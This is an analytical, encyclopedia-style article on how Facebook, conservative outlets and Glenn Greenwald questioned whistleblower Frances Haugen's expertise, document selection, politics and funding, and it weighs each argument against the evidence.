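# Attacks on the motives of Frances Haugen and other technology-industry whistleblowers

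## What Frances Haugen disclosed and how the response unfolded

Frances Haugen, an American product manager, copied tens of thousands of pages of Facebook's internal research and, in 2021, passed them to regulators, members of Congress and journalists. Facebook and its allies argued that Haugen and the press had misread the documents. They also argued about Haugen herself, citing how little time she had spent at the company, which party she favoured and who was helping to pay for her campaign. Other people who have spoken out against technology companies, before her and since, have met a similar mixture of replies.

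### The disclosures

Haugen grew up in Iowa City, the daughter of two professors. She earned a degree in electrical and computer engineering at Olin College and an MBA at Harvard, according to a profile by Morris (2021), *How Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen became the company’s worst nightmare*. From 2006 she worked as a product manager at Google, Pinterest and Yelp, mostly on ranking and recommendation systems, the software that decides which items a user sees and in what order. In her written testimony to the Senate, the *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she said she joined Facebook in 2019 because someone close to her had become radicalised online and she wanted to help make the platform less toxic.

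Her first job at Facebook was lead product manager for civic misinformation, in a group called Civic Integrity that worked on risks to elections. Her team covered the places where Facebook had no outside fact-checkers, which was most of the world. After the 2020 election, Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity and spread its staff among other teams. Haugen later told senators that this was when she concluded the company would not fix its problems without outside help. Her last job was in counter-espionage, where her team tracked governments that used Facebook to spy on people. She quit in May 2021, after less than two years at the company. Neither job involved children or Instagram, which Facebook owns, and much of the later dispute is about this.

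The files she took included research reports, internal discussion and notes from briefings with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive. She described the research on teenagers as open to anyone in the company. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices what listed companies tell investors. Their central charge, quoted by CBS News, which published the complaints, was that Facebook broke securities law through "material misrepresentations and omissions". Taking concerns about teenagers and hate speech to the SEC could also offer legal protection, because a report to the agency can count as a protected disclosure, meaning a report of wrongdoing for which the law forbids retaliation. Haugen has credited two federal statutes, the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts, with protecting her in this way.

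Congress also received documents, as did the attorneys general of California, Vermont, Tennessee, Massachusetts and Nebraska. Among journalists, she at first dealt only with Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal*. The news organisations that joined later worked from copies in which, Morris notes, the names of users and low-level employees were redacted.

Haugen alleged that Facebook's own researchers had found its products harming some teenagers and spreading hate and misinformation, and that executives knew of remedies but rejected those that threatened growth. She also alleged that the company misled the public and its investors about what it knew. She blamed Facebook's incentives and did not accuse it of setting out to do harm.

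### From September to December 2021

The *Journal* began publishing its series, The Facebook Files, on 13 September. In *Facebook has been working hard to spin recent press around the company*, an article for the campaign group Media Matters, Carter (2021) counted nine parts. The topics included a lenient enforcement programme for celebrities and other prominent users, the effect of Instagram on teenage girls, and a ranking algorithm that fostered discord. Because Haugen was still anonymous, Facebook's early replies dealt with the documents rather than their source. The company issued a statement under the name of Nick Clegg, its vice president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, accusing the *Journal* of mischaracterising the research. On 30 September Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, told a Senate subcommittee that the research on teenagers was "not a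 bombshell".

On Sunday 3 October, Haugen revealed her identity in the *Journal* and in an interview on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. She told the programme that whenever the public's interest conflicted with Facebook's, the company chose its own, "like making more money" (CBS News, *Highlights from 60 Minutes' interview with the Facebook whistleblower*). Eight hours before the interview aired, Clegg gave CNN an interview that the network's newsletter, *We need to admit reality, Facebook whistleblower says* (2021), called a clear effort to get ahead of the broadcast.

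She testified two days later, on 5 October, before the Senate subcommittee on consumer protection. The transcript, which fills most of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), shows little disagreement between the two parties. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, compared the documents to the files that brought down the tobacco companies' defence. Marsha Blackburn, the senior Republican, said Facebook had misrepresented its own research to the committee. Late in the hearing, Blackburn read out a message that Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, had just released. Stone pointed out that Haugen "did not work on child safety or Instagram" and had no direct knowledge of the subject from her job. Blackburn responded by inviting him to testify under oath.

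The argument then widened to the people around Haugen. On 18 October a company account on Twitter announced that more than 30 journalists were finishing a coordinated series on leaked documents, under conditions set by a public-relations team, and called the project an "orchestrated 'gotcha' campaign". Two days later Politico reported that Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay and a critic of large technology companies, was supporting her effort. According to The Hill's summary of the report, *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower*, Omidyar had given $150,000 the year before to Whistleblower Aid, the nonprofit that supplied her lawyers, and his philanthropic organisation Luminate was handling her press and government relations in Europe.

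News organisations did coordinate their coverage. Haugen had given documents to seventeen American outlets, including the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and CNN, and to others in Europe. They had agreed to start publishing on Monday 25 October, but the first stories came out on Friday the 22nd. The *Columbia Journalism Review* found the arrangement extraordinary because these outlets normally compete fiercely. It also reported that journalists mocked Facebook's complaint because Facebook, like nearly every large company, gives reporters information under embargo.

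Zuckerberg renamed the company Meta Platforms that autumn. In late December the *Journal* published a long account of how the company had handled the affair, which Fox Business carried as *Facebook's pushback*. The *Journal* reported that on the day after the *60 Minutes* broadcast, Facebook's Washington staff began telephoning lawmakers and advocacy groups on the right to say that Haugen was trying to help Democrats. Facebook's lobbyists later warned Democratic aides that Republicans were focused instead on the company's ban on posts supporting Kyle Rittenhouse, the teenager who shot two people dead during unrest in Wisconsin and was acquitted by a jury. People in both parties told the paper that the company was trying to divide lawmakers before they could agree on new rules. The company also considered suing Haugen but dropped the idea because it would look like an attempt to silence a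 whistleblower.

This account is the main evidence that Facebook privately promoted attacks on Haugen's motives, but it relies heavily on unnamed people and comes from the newspaper whose series Facebook was disputing. Stone said on the record that the company would not apologise when others mischaracterised its work. The *Journal* named the *Washington Free Beacon* as one of the conservative outlets that had published stories about Haugen's politics. The *Free Beacon* responded on 30 December with *The Facebook Scandal That Wasn't* (2021), which accused the *Journal* of spinning a tale about Facebook "in cahoots with the right". The timing also does not settle who prompted whom. Hostile articles appeared within hours of the calls, but the *Journal* says that some conservative commentators doubted Haugen's motives as soon as they learned her name.

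### Motive attacks and other replies

A motive attack is a reply that tries to make people doubt a claim by questioning why the speaker is making it, or on whose behalf. Critics of whistleblowers often combine motive attacks with other kinds of reply, so it helps to give each kind a fixed name.

| Reply | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise challenge | The person was too junior, too briefly employed or in the wrong team to know | Stone's message that Haugen did not work on child safety |
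| Partisan claim | The person is acting for a political party or movement | Facebook staff telling conservatives that Haugen was trying to help Democrats |
| Backer claim | A funder, rival or public-relations firm stands behind the person | Facebook representatives telling reporters that Haugen was a proxy for Omidyar |
| Selection charge | Someone picked the disclosed documents to mislead, and they do not represent the whole | Clegg's statement that the *Journal* relied on cherry-picked documents |
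| Personnel-record claim | The employer dismissed the person for poor performance or misconduct | "We fired her for missing her targets" (invented for illustration; Haugen resigned) |

The partisan claim and the backer claim are plainly attacks on motive. The personnel-record claim usually is too, because it can make listeners suspect a grudge, though it can also cast doubt on the person's competence. The expertise challenge and the selection charge need not concern motive. A careful reader would raise such objections against any witness and any set of documents, even when nobody questions the witness's sincerity.

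Haugen's own testimony gives both objections some support. At least four times during the hearing, she told senators that she had not worked on children's issues and knew about them only from documents. When Senator Ted Cruz asked whether press reports of the Instagram findings were accurate, she said they matched the papers she had read but that she could not speak for the research Facebook had not released. So Stone was right about her job, and nobody outside Facebook could tell from her files alone how typical they were. Facebook could settle that by publishing the rest, so the charge that her files were selective is much stronger when the company produces the missing research than when it merely says the research exists.

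The challenge to Haugen's expertise is stronger against some of her claims than others. She told Senator Maria Cantwell that in April 2020 staff gave Zuckerberg a list of changes that would make Facebook "less viral, less twitchy". One was to drop a component of the ranking formula that, according to Facebook's research, spread hate speech and misinformation. Haugen said he declined to drop it, even in countries at risk of violence, if doing so would reduce "meaningful social interactions", a company measure that rose with comments and reshares. Her account came from notes of the meeting. When Cantwell asked why he had decided that way, Haugen suggested that it was because staff bonuses depended on the measure. She stressed that this was only an interpretation she and Horwitz had reached while reading the notes. Her absence from the meeting is a good reason to treat that theory as tentative,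 since someone who was there could confirm or correct it, but it is no reason to doubt the notes.

A reply to an allegation can be true without rebutting it. Conservative outlets reported that Haugen had given just under $2,000 to Democratic politicians over five years, but her donations are not evidence about what teenage girls told Facebook's researchers. They would matter more for a claim that rested on her word alone, such as her statement, in written answers to the committee, that Facebook cultivated a fear of being labelled a traitor from her first day of orientation. They could also matter indirectly if her politics had influenced which documents she copied, but that is an objection to her selection, which would have to be tested by looking at the documents she left behind.

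### Where the sides part

Haugen's critics and defenders accept some of the same facts but draw different conclusions from them. She did not work on teenagers' mental health, organisations that Omidyar funds helped her, and the papers she disclosed came from inside Facebook.

Facebook treated Haugen's lack of direct knowledge, meaning knowledge from her own work rather than from reading colleagues' documents, as a serious defect. Her defenders could reply that the researchers whose reports she copied had direct knowledge, and that she only passed the reports on. This leaves open whether she needed expertise to do that, and how much of her own interpretation of the reports a listener should accept.

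The two sides also disagree about whether the documents fairly represent Facebook's research and whether her allegations proved correct when others checked them.

Critics also question whom Haugen was acting for, and see a political operation with professional publicists. Haugen has denied any partisan motive and has said that she accepted limited assistance, but no money, from nonprofits linked to Omidyar. The dispute is partly factual, about who approached whom and when. But even if all the facts were known, people could still disagree about whether a whistleblower's politics or funding should change anyone's view of documents that the public can read.

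The last question is whether such attacks change what the public believes or what legislators do. According to the *Journal*'s sources, Facebook's staff expected the partisan claim to break up an alliance between Republicans and Democrats who wanted to regulate the company.

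## Facebook's case that she lacked direct knowledge and misread selected documents

According to the *Journal*, Facebook's staff raised Haugen's politics in private conversations with lawmakers and reporters. In public, executives argued instead that she had not worked on the subjects she testified about, and that she and the press had misread a small, unrepresentative part of Facebook's research. They also defended the company's record, which was most of what they said until the day of the hearing.

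### The company's defence of its record

The fullest early statement came from Clegg, in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, which he posted during the first week of the newspaper's series. He accepted that it was legitimate to hold Facebook to account over vaccine misinformation, content moderation and the well-being of teenagers. But he rejected as "just plain false" the allegation that the company studies its own effects and then wilfully ignores findings it dislikes. He wrote that researchers propose many changes, some of which would do more harm than good because they would damage other goals. On this view, a rejected proposal is weak evidence of indifference. He added that research on social media and well-being was young and that no single study could be conclusive.

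Clegg also complained that the *Journal* had ascribed "egregiously false motives" to Facebook's leaders and employees. He had a point, since notes of a meeting may record that managers turned down a proposal but not why. Haugen had this problem when she tried to explain Zuckerberg's decision of April 2020. But Clegg made his own claim about the journalists' motives when he called the newspaper's mischaracterisations "deliberate", and he gave no evidence for it.

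Lena Pietsch, Facebook's director of policy communications, answered the *60 Minutes* broadcast point by point. CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"* contains her replies, which do not mention Haugen's job or credentials. Pietsch argued that Facebook has a commercial reason to fight hateful content because it is bad for advertisers. She also said that if any research had identified "an exact solution", industry and governments would have solved these problems long ago. That standard is too demanding, because Haugen was not asking for exact solutions. One of her examples was a rule that users must open a link before they share it, which she said would reduce misinformation while slowing growth only slightly.

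On the morning of the hearing, NPR interviewed Monika Bickert, Facebook's vice president of content policy (*Facebook pushes back on whistleblower claims it's endangering users*, 2021). She described two occasions on which Facebook had accepted lower engagement or revenue. In January 2018 it changed its ranking system to favour posts from family and friends, expecting engagement to fall. Around the 2020 election it stopped running political advertisements, and it kept the ban until March despite lost revenue and complaints. Both examples count against Haugen's most sweeping statement, that Facebook "consistently" resolved conflicts between profit and safety in favour of profit, but they do not explain particular decisions. When the presenter, Steve Inskeep, asked Bickert twice about Zuckerberg's decision of April 2020, she first cited the advertising ban and then described the purpose of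 the 2018 change.

Zuckerberg posted a note to employees that evening that did not name Haugen (McGregor, 2021, *Mark Zuckerberg says he's 'proud of everything' Facebook does*). He made much of his case through questions, asking why Facebook had built an industry-leading research programme if it wanted to ignore research, and why it employed more people to fight harmful content than any other company in its field if it did not care about such content. *Zuckerberg Zags*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, took up these questions one by one. It answered the first by pointing to oil companies, whose own researchers understood the damage their products did while the companies misled the public. The comparison defeats Zuckerberg's inference by showing that a company can fund research and ignore it, but it does not establish that Facebook ignored its own.

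Zuckerberg also called it "deeply illogical" to argue that Facebook deliberately pushes content that makes people angry to make money. Haugen had instead claimed that the company knew its ranking system promoted such content as a side effect, and left the system in place because it kept people on the site longer. Hours before Zuckerberg's comment, she had told Blumenthal that she did not think Facebook ever "set out to make a destructive platform", and she told Senator Ed Markey much the same about divisive content.

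### The turn to Haugen's job

Stone's message, which he released while Haugen was still testifying, shifted the argument from Facebook's record to hers. Pietsch then said, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook fires back after whistleblower claims*, that Haugen had worked at Facebook for less than two years, had managed no employees and had never attended a "decision-point meeting" with top executives. She added that Haugen had "testified more than six times to not working on the subject matter in question". Pietsch closed by agreeing that Congress should write new rules for the internet.

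Bickert then gave a round of television interviews. In one, which Fox News titled *Facebook content policy VP slams whistleblower*, she said of Haugen, "She's not an expert in these areas." She compared Haugen to a journalist who reads a colleague's story and then claims to be an expert on its subject. Such a journalist could not vouch for the story or answer questions it left open, but could still report its contents accurately.

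Bickert also called the documents stolen three times in a CNN interview on the day of the hearing, and again with Yahoo Finance, according to Vice's *Facebook Is Trying to Delegitimize and Discredit Frances Haugen*. Mike Isaac, who covered Facebook for the *New York Times*, agreed with a reader that the company was sending a message to future whistleblowers, though Vice cautioned that this was only a theory. When Ortutay, a technology writer at the Associated Press, asked whether "stolen" meant that Facebook planned to sue, Bickert said she could not answer. How Haugen obtained the documents may affect what people think of her character, but it does not affect whether the research in them is sound. Anyone who calls them stolen from Facebook also concedes that they are genuine.

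Bickert made her most useful point to Yahoo Finance, when she said that the documents contained a survey of about 40 teenage Instagram users who were already struggling with their mental health, and that it was not peer-reviewed research. Anyone with the study could check that, and it would matter regardless of who had leaked it. But on CNN she had cited a "stolen survey" as evidence that the majority of teenagers were having a good experience. If she meant the same survey, her arguments conflict, because a sample too small and too unusual to reveal harm also cannot show that most teenagers are doing well.

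Several of the company's statements about Haugen pair a fact with a suggestion that goes further:

| Statement | The factual claim | The suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Stone: she did not work on child safety or Instagram | True, and Haugen said so at the hearing | She cannot know what the research found |
| Pietsch: under two years, no direct reports | Her dates of employment confirm the first part, and nothing in her testimony contradicts the second | She was too junior to understand the company |
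| Pietsch: no decision meetings with top executives | Fits her testimony, which relied on notes of Zuckerberg's briefings | She cannot know what executives decided |
| Bickert: she stole the documents | Haugen copied internal files and took them with her | She is a thief, so nobody should trust her account |

Facebook's strongest point is that Haugen had not attended decision meetings. She told Cruz about Project Daisy, a plan to remove likes from Instagram. She said the company's research had found the change ineffective as long as users could still comment, yet a presentation to Zuckerberg recommended it because government, journalists and academics wanted it. She knew about both this and the April 2020 decision from documents. Facebook employed people who had attended such discussions, and a competing account from one of them would have made its challenge far stronger, but Pietsch's statement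 offered none.

### What Haugen said about her own knowledge

Pietsch's claim about the testimony is easy to check against the transcript that the Senate Commerce Committee published. Haugen said eight times that she did not work on something a senator had raised:

| Senator | Subject | Haugen's words |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn | Deletion of under-age users' data | "I didn't work directly on that" |
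| Blackburn | Permission for research on children under 13 | "I don't work on that" |
| Klobuchar | How profitable teenagers are | "I did not work directly on that" |
| Moran | Revenue from user data | "I've never worked on that" |
| Lee | Approval of advertisements aimed at teenagers | "I did not work directly on the ad approval system" |
| Markey | Whether she took the teenage research to her supervisors | "I did not work directly on anything involving teen mental health" |
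| Cruz | Internal discussion of the Instagram findings | "I did not work directly on issues concerning children" |
| Lummis | What Congress should ask Facebook for | "I do not work on teens or child safety myself" |

Pietsch's count was right, and if anything slightly low. No senator had asked Haugen whether she worked on these things; she volunteered each time that she had not. She also said twice, once to Cruz and once to Markey, that she knew about the subject only from research she had read.

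The phrase "the subject matter in question" is more misleading. Haugen's central allegation about children was that Facebook's products harm them, but only the last three disclaimers concern children's safety or mental health in general. The other five are about how Facebook deletes data, gets permission for studies, earns money and approves advertisements. Someone who heard Pietsch's statement without reading the transcript could easily have thought Haugen had disowned her main allegation more than six times.

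Haugen did have direct knowledge of other subjects. She told senators that her counter-espionage team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about, and that even a basic detection system would have found many more. The team tracked Chinese operators who used Facebook to watch Uyghur populations abroad, and it saw the Iranian government spying on other states. She called this understaffing a national security issue and said she was speaking to other parts of Congress about it. She also saw what followed the break-up of Civic Integrity. Most of her next team of seven had come from that group, she said, and within six months of the reorganisation they had all left the team, over a period of six weeks.

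Haugen's knowledge of ranking systems came from her career more than from her job at Facebook. She told Senator John Thune that by criticising systems that rank posts by how much reaction they provoke, she was "basically damning 10 years of my own work". At Pinterest she had watched the feed change from one that users largely chose to one that software chose. Bickert's remark that she was no expert is therefore fair about adolescent mental health, but unfair if it is taken to cover ranking.

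The transcript also contains better evidence for Facebook's case than Pietsch's tally. When Blackburn asked why the head of Instagram had not wanted to hear that a user had joined at the age of eight, Haugen answered by describing how counter-espionage was staffed. She suggested that managers there had reason not to look for problems they could not handle. The same may well have been true of under-age accounts, but she was applying what she knew about one team to another.

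She made a clearer mistake when answering Senator John Hickenlooper. He recalled a Facebook representative telling the committee that eight in ten users felt the site made their lives better. Haugen replied that it was shocking to see no problem if 20 per cent of users "could be facing serious mental health issues". But users who did not say the site made their lives better were not necessarily reporting mental illness. In the same answer she predicted, without citing research, that women would have brittle bones in 60 years because of choices Facebook had made.

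Facebook's executives did not use these examples. Ortutay asked Bickert whether she could point to anything untruthful in the testimony, and Bickert replied that Haugen's side had mischaracterised the Instagram research as showing a toxic experience. Ortutay noted that the company had not identified any factual errors in the testimony or the press reports. Without a specific correction to check, senators had to decide whether to trust Haugen or the company.

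Haugen told Senator Amy Klobuchar that Facebook had relaxed its emergency safeguards after the 2020 election because "they wanted that growth back". In written answers after the hearing, she said that she had no direct role in, or knowledge of, decisions about moderating American content, so her statement about why the company relaxed the safeguards was an inference.

The company had responded to the substance of this claim. Pietsch told CBS that Facebook adjusted the measures in response to signals on the platform and advice from law enforcement, and kept those it still needed in place through February. According to Poynter, a journalism institute, Clegg said on CNN that it was "ludicrous" to blame social media for the 6 January attack on the Capitol. Bickert likewise put the responsibility on those who broke the law and those who incited them, in an interview that Media Matters (2021) transcribed.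 Only Pietsch addressed Haugen's point about why Facebook changed its settings. Clegg and Bickert were answering the larger accusation that Facebook caused the riot.

### Replies from a senator and former colleagues

Samidh Chakrabarti, who had founded Civic Integrity and recently left Facebook, had the seniority that Haugen lacked. He posted a screenshot of Pietsch's statement on Twitter and replied that he had worked at the company for more than six years, had numerous direct reports and had been in many decision meetings with top executives. He called Haugen's views on regulating algorithms, opening up research and independent oversight "entirely valid for debate".

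The *Journal*'s December account, which Fox Business reprinted, dates this tweet to September. That must be an error, because the tweet follows the wording of a statement Pietsch issued on 5 October. The technology site Protocol also treated the tweet as a reply to Stone and Pietsch, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Former Facebook Staffers React to Company's Unapologetic Response to Whistleblower*. Chakrabarti's reply undermines the suggestion that only someone too junior to understand Facebook could hold Haugen's opinions. He called three policy positions worth debating, but he did not vouch for her reading of the research on teenagers.

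Blackburn answered the challenge to Haugen's expertise by inviting Stone to testify under oath. If direct knowledge mattered so much, Facebook could send someone who had it. It had sent Davis, the head of safety, five days earlier. Klobuchar complained that Davis had evaded a question about how Facebook values young users over their lifetimes, and Cruz complained that she had said the Instagram findings needed context and then would not provide it. A company decides which of its knowledgeable employees may speak for it, and when they avoid the main questions, a former employee with documents may be the best witness available. Facebook later sent Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, who testified in December.

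Some former communications staff thought Facebook's response excessive. Nu Wexler, who had worked in policy communications at Facebook, Google and Twitter, told Protocol that the statement about Haugen was "beyond the pale" and bad public relations. Another former communications employee, whom Protocol did not name, called the response a mistake and Haugen "a pretty credible messenger". Katie Harbath, a public policy director at Facebook for ten years, said that employees had expertise worth hearing whether or not they managed anyone. She guessed that the company had given up its habit of apologising because it "wasn't working".

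These are mostly opinions about tactics and manners, and they are weak evidence of whether Haugen was right. The *Journal* found similar disagreement at the top of the company. Its sources said Clegg was among those who advised restraint, while two board members, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, encouraged Zuckerberg to push back.

### The selection charge

In mid-October the company returned to the subject of the documents. John Pinette, its vice president of communications, accused news organisations of an orchestrated campaign in a Twitter thread on 18 October, the text of which Gruber (2021) posted on his blog. Pinette's better argument was that "a curated selection out of millions of documents" could not support fair conclusions about Facebook. He explained that employees share unfinished work and debate options, and that not every suggestion stands up to scrutiny.

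Zuckerberg repeated the charge to investors a week later, on an earnings call described in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple* (Vanian, 2021). He said that good-faith criticism helped the company improve, but that he saw instead "a coordinated effort to selectively use leaked documents to paint a false picture". He denied that Facebook left problems unsolved because it cared only about money. He said the hard questions were about competing social values, such as free expression against the reduction of harm, or encryption that protects users' privacy but hampers the police.

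Zuckerberg combined two separate complaints, that the news organisations coordinated and that they used the documents selectively. The organisations did coordinate, and Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, called them a "quasi-consortium". But reporters can agree on a publication date and still act in good faith, and their agreement doesn't affect whether the documents are misleading.

Haugen chose which files to copy, and journalists then chose which passages to quote. Competition among reporters is a reasonable check on the quoting. The American outlets shared a collection of more than ten thousand pages, according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*, so each could see if another had quoted unfairly. But competition is no check on what Haugen copied, because the outlets were all working from the same files.

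The charge that Haugen's documents were selective is Facebook's best argument because it does not depend on her rank, politics or character. It would stand even if every document were genuine and every quotation accurate. Haugen conceded its premise in her answer to Cruz about the unreleased research. Her collection may also be skewed, since she worked on teams that dealt with misinformation and spying and was looking for evidence that Facebook had failed to act. She could easily have left out occasions when the company did act.

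The charge is much stronger against some of her claims than others. Blumenthal began his questions by asking whether Facebook's research had "ever" found that its platforms could harm the mental health of children and teenagers. One sound study is enough to answer yes, regardless of how Haugen chose it. But she also made claims about how Facebook usually behaved, saying that it "consistently" favoured profit and later that it did so "any time" it faced even a tiny loss of growth. Testing those claims requires looking for occasions when Facebook accepted such a loss, including any in files she did not copy. Pinette therefore went too far when he wrote that her selection could "in no way" support fair conclusions, but he was right about her broadest claims.

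The obvious way for Facebook to support the charge was to release more research, and it released some. Blackburn said that the company had put out two studies before Davis's hearing, and Zuckerberg promised in his note to make more public. Senators wanted much more. Senator Ben Ray Luján had asked Davis for the data behind the research, with personal information removed. Blumenthal said the company would not even tell the committee when it might decide about further documents. The *Journal* reported that Facebook had also not shared its research on Instagram and teenage girls with its outside safety advisory board, some of whose members considered resigning when they read about it.

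A complete list of the studies Facebook had run on, say, Instagram and teenagers over five years would have been more useful than a few more reassuring studies, because Facebook would have picked those and critics could have accused it of selectivity in return. The list would have needed to include the remedies that researchers proposed and what managers decided about each. If it had shown that Facebook adopted most of the remedies, including costly ones, Haugen could hardly have maintained that the company consistently chose profit, while a list showing that it adopted few would have deprived Facebook of its best argument.

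Facebook's decision to hold the rest back is fairly weak evidence that the material was damaging, since a company has other reasons to keep research private, including users' privacy, the risk of lawsuits and the need for staff to write frankly. Haugen accepted part of this. She told Senator Rick Scott that Facebook should have a year, or perhaps 18 months, to keep a piece of research to itself.

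Zuckerberg also objected in his note that if critics attack companies that study their own effects, other companies will learn that "it's safer not to look at all". Pixel Envy called this a mafioso threat, but it is also a sensible prediction about incentives. Zuckerberg promised that Facebook would continue its research anyway.

By December, according to the *Journal*, Facebook had limited internal discussions of research on subjects such as mental health to the people directly involved. Researchers said they had to submit sensitive work to company lawyers, who sometimes asked them to cut examples of problems from internal posts. Facebook acknowledged changes to its research operations and said the work would continue. In a later letter to the company, Senator Chuck Grassley cited two more whistleblowers who alleged they had been told to avoid research that could expose the company to liability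 under a children's privacy law. Such restrictions also make the charge of cherry-picking harder to test, because fewer employees can tell whether a leaked study is typical of the rest.

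## The case that she served a political campaign

While Facebook's executives questioned Haugen's expertise and her choice of documents, conservative journalists looked into her politics and concluded that she was a Democratic activist who wanted Facebook to remove more conservative speech. Glenn Greenwald, who had reported Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance, worried less about her party than about the billionaire who was helping to pay for her publicity. He argued that rich donors end up controlling the campaigns they fund, even when they try not to.

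### The conservative critique

The Washington Free Beacon's *Top Democratic Operative Bill Burton Advising Facebook Whistleblower* (2021) appeared on 4 October, the day after the *60 Minutes* broadcast. In it, Eliana Johnson was the first to report that Burton, once a deputy press secretary in Barack Obama's White House, was advising Haugen through his public relations firm, Bryson Gillette. Johnson had one source with direct knowledge of the arrangement and about six with indirect knowledge, but she could not establish when it began. She noted that Burton sat on the board of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against companies like Facebook. He had also compared those companies to cigarette makers, as Haugen was about to do in the Senate. Johnson wrote that Burton's role suggested Haugen's argument was "part of a broader Democratic initiative".

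The Daily Wire's *Facebook Whistleblower Is Leftist Activist* followed a day later. Its reporter found that Haugen had made more than twenty donations, all to Democrats, including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, one of the most left-wing members of Congress. He listed remarks she had made in earlier jobs about bias and inclusion, and a tax lien that the government had since released. He also objected to her lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, whose co-founder Mark Zaid had represented the official whose complaint about Donald Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president led to Trump's first impeachment.

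The Daily Wire then published *Facebook ‘Whistleblower’ Is Working With Jen Psaki’s Former PR Firm*. Psaki, by then President Biden's press secretary, had advised the firm, Bryson Gillette, until September 2020, and its leaders included former aides to Elizabeth Warren and Hillary Clinton. The Federalist, another conservative outlet, called Haugen a "partisan operative".

These writers had a reason to connect her politics with censorship. The Federalist recalled that Psaki had announced in July 2021 that the White House was flagging posts for Facebook that it considered disinformation. Biden had said of social media sites, "They're killing people." To The Federalist, Haugen was making the same case when she told senators that dangerous talk online had led to deaths. The two statements are less alike than they look, since Biden was talking about false claims about vaccines and the passage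 The Federalist quoted from Haugen was about violence. But conservatives could reasonably worry about how a government that was already flagging posts would use new powers over Facebook.

They feared more decisions like the one Facebook made in October 2020, when it limited the spread of a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden, the future president's son. The Daily Wire said the story was true and that Facebook had no evidence otherwise. A company that makes such a mistake just before an election is a poor judge of political truth, and new pressure to act against misinformation could lead it to make more.

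The Daily Wire then tried to connect Haugen with the episode. Citing The Post Millennial, another conservative site, it said she "appears to have been part of the team responsible". The only reason it gave was that she had worked in Civic Integrity. Nothing it reported contradicts her written answer to the Senate that she had no direct role in moderating American content.

Michael Brendan Dougherty made a more careful argument in *National Review*, which Mediaite's *Right-Wing Media Seeks to Discredit Facebook Whistleblower* quotes at length. He agreed that Facebook threatened self-government, privacy and its users' mental health. But he complained that critics on the left, including Haugen, could not distinguish conservatives' own behavior on Facebook from the effects of its design on them. If people were already angry and used the site to say so, changing the site would not make them less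 angry. Whether the site causes the anger is a factual question, and Facebook's research on its ranking formula is relevant to it regardless of Haugen's politics. Dougherty nevertheless told readers not to "fall for this ongoing whistleblower operation".

### What her donations show

Several outlets counted Haugen's donations, with different results:

| Outlet | Number of donations | Total | Period |
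|---|---|---|---|
| The Daily Wire | More than 20 | Not given | Since 2016 |
| The Federalist | More than 40 | More than $2,000 | Since 2015 |
| The National Pulse, as reported by Mediaite | Not given | $2,000 | Since December 2016 |
| The *Journal*, as reprinted by Fox Business | Not given | Just under $2,000 | Five years to December 2021 |

The different starting dates could explain the small gap between the totals, but probably not why The Federalist counted about twice as many donations as The Daily Wire. Some of the money went through ActBlue, an online service that passes small donations to Democratic candidates and groups, and the two outlets may have counted those gifts differently. The average gift was about $50, based on The Federalist's figures. The National Pulse reported that her most recent donation was in August 2021, after she had left Facebook and while she was helping the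 *Journal* with its series.

Haugen regularly made modest donations to Democrats. This is good evidence of how she votes, but weak evidence of why she copied the documents. The Daily Wire itself pointed out that Facebook's employees "donated overwhelmingly to Democrats". If most people who could have leaked the research give to Democrats, a leaker would probably be a Democratic donor whether or not the leak was partisan.

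Burton's role is better evidence, because few former Facebook employees have a White House veteran handling their press. But Haugen wanted new laws while Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so she might have hired a Democratic firm even if she had no loyalty to the party. Burton later represented Sarah Wynn-Williams, another former Facebook employee, so he may simply have specialised in such clients.

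### Greenwald's critique

On 25 October, as the consortium of news organisations was publishing its stories and Haugen was testifying in London, Greenwald (2021) attacked her supporters in *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal*. He shared the conservative outlets' low opinion of Zaid, but his reason was that Zaid had demanded prison for Snowden and for Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. He wrote mainly about Pierre Omidyar, the eBay founder whose organisations were helping Haugen.

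Greenwald argued that a handful of billionaires fund most of the groups that want tighter control of online "disinformation" and "extremism." People who depend on a single rich donor learn what he likes and avoid displeasing him, usually without being told to. A few like-minded donors can therefore decide what everyone else may say on the internet, which Greenwald thought dangerous even if they mean well.

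Greenwald's evidence came from his own career. In 2013 he had co-founded The Intercept, a news site that Omidyar funded almost entirely, and he worked there for eight years, which he disclosed at length. The two men disagreed bitterly about Trump and Russia, and Greenwald often attacked groups that Omidyar was financing, but he said that as far as he knew Omidyar never interfered with the site's journalism. Greenwald said the pressure came from senior editors, who could not have earned nearly as much anywhere else and so hired reporters whose views matched Omidyar's. He considered this "basic self-preservation" rather than corruption.

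The argument that Omidyar's money helped determine which whistleblowers the public heard from is stronger than the claim that Haugen was a party operative, because it could be true even if Haugen believed everything she said and Omidyar never tried to influence her. A former employee with equally good documents but a complaint that no billionaire cared about would have had a harder time being heard.

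But Greenwald went further when he called it "inevitable" that a main funder's politics will dominate a project. He took Omidyar's money for years and kept attacking Omidyar's opinions. He explains the difference by saying that the editors could not afford to lose their jobs, which suggests looking for dependence on a funder rather than funding alone. His description of the editors also calls for some caution, because he had resigned in protest at their handling of an article he wrote about Joe Biden before the 2020 election, and he was inferring their private reasons from their hiring choices.

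### Who paid for what

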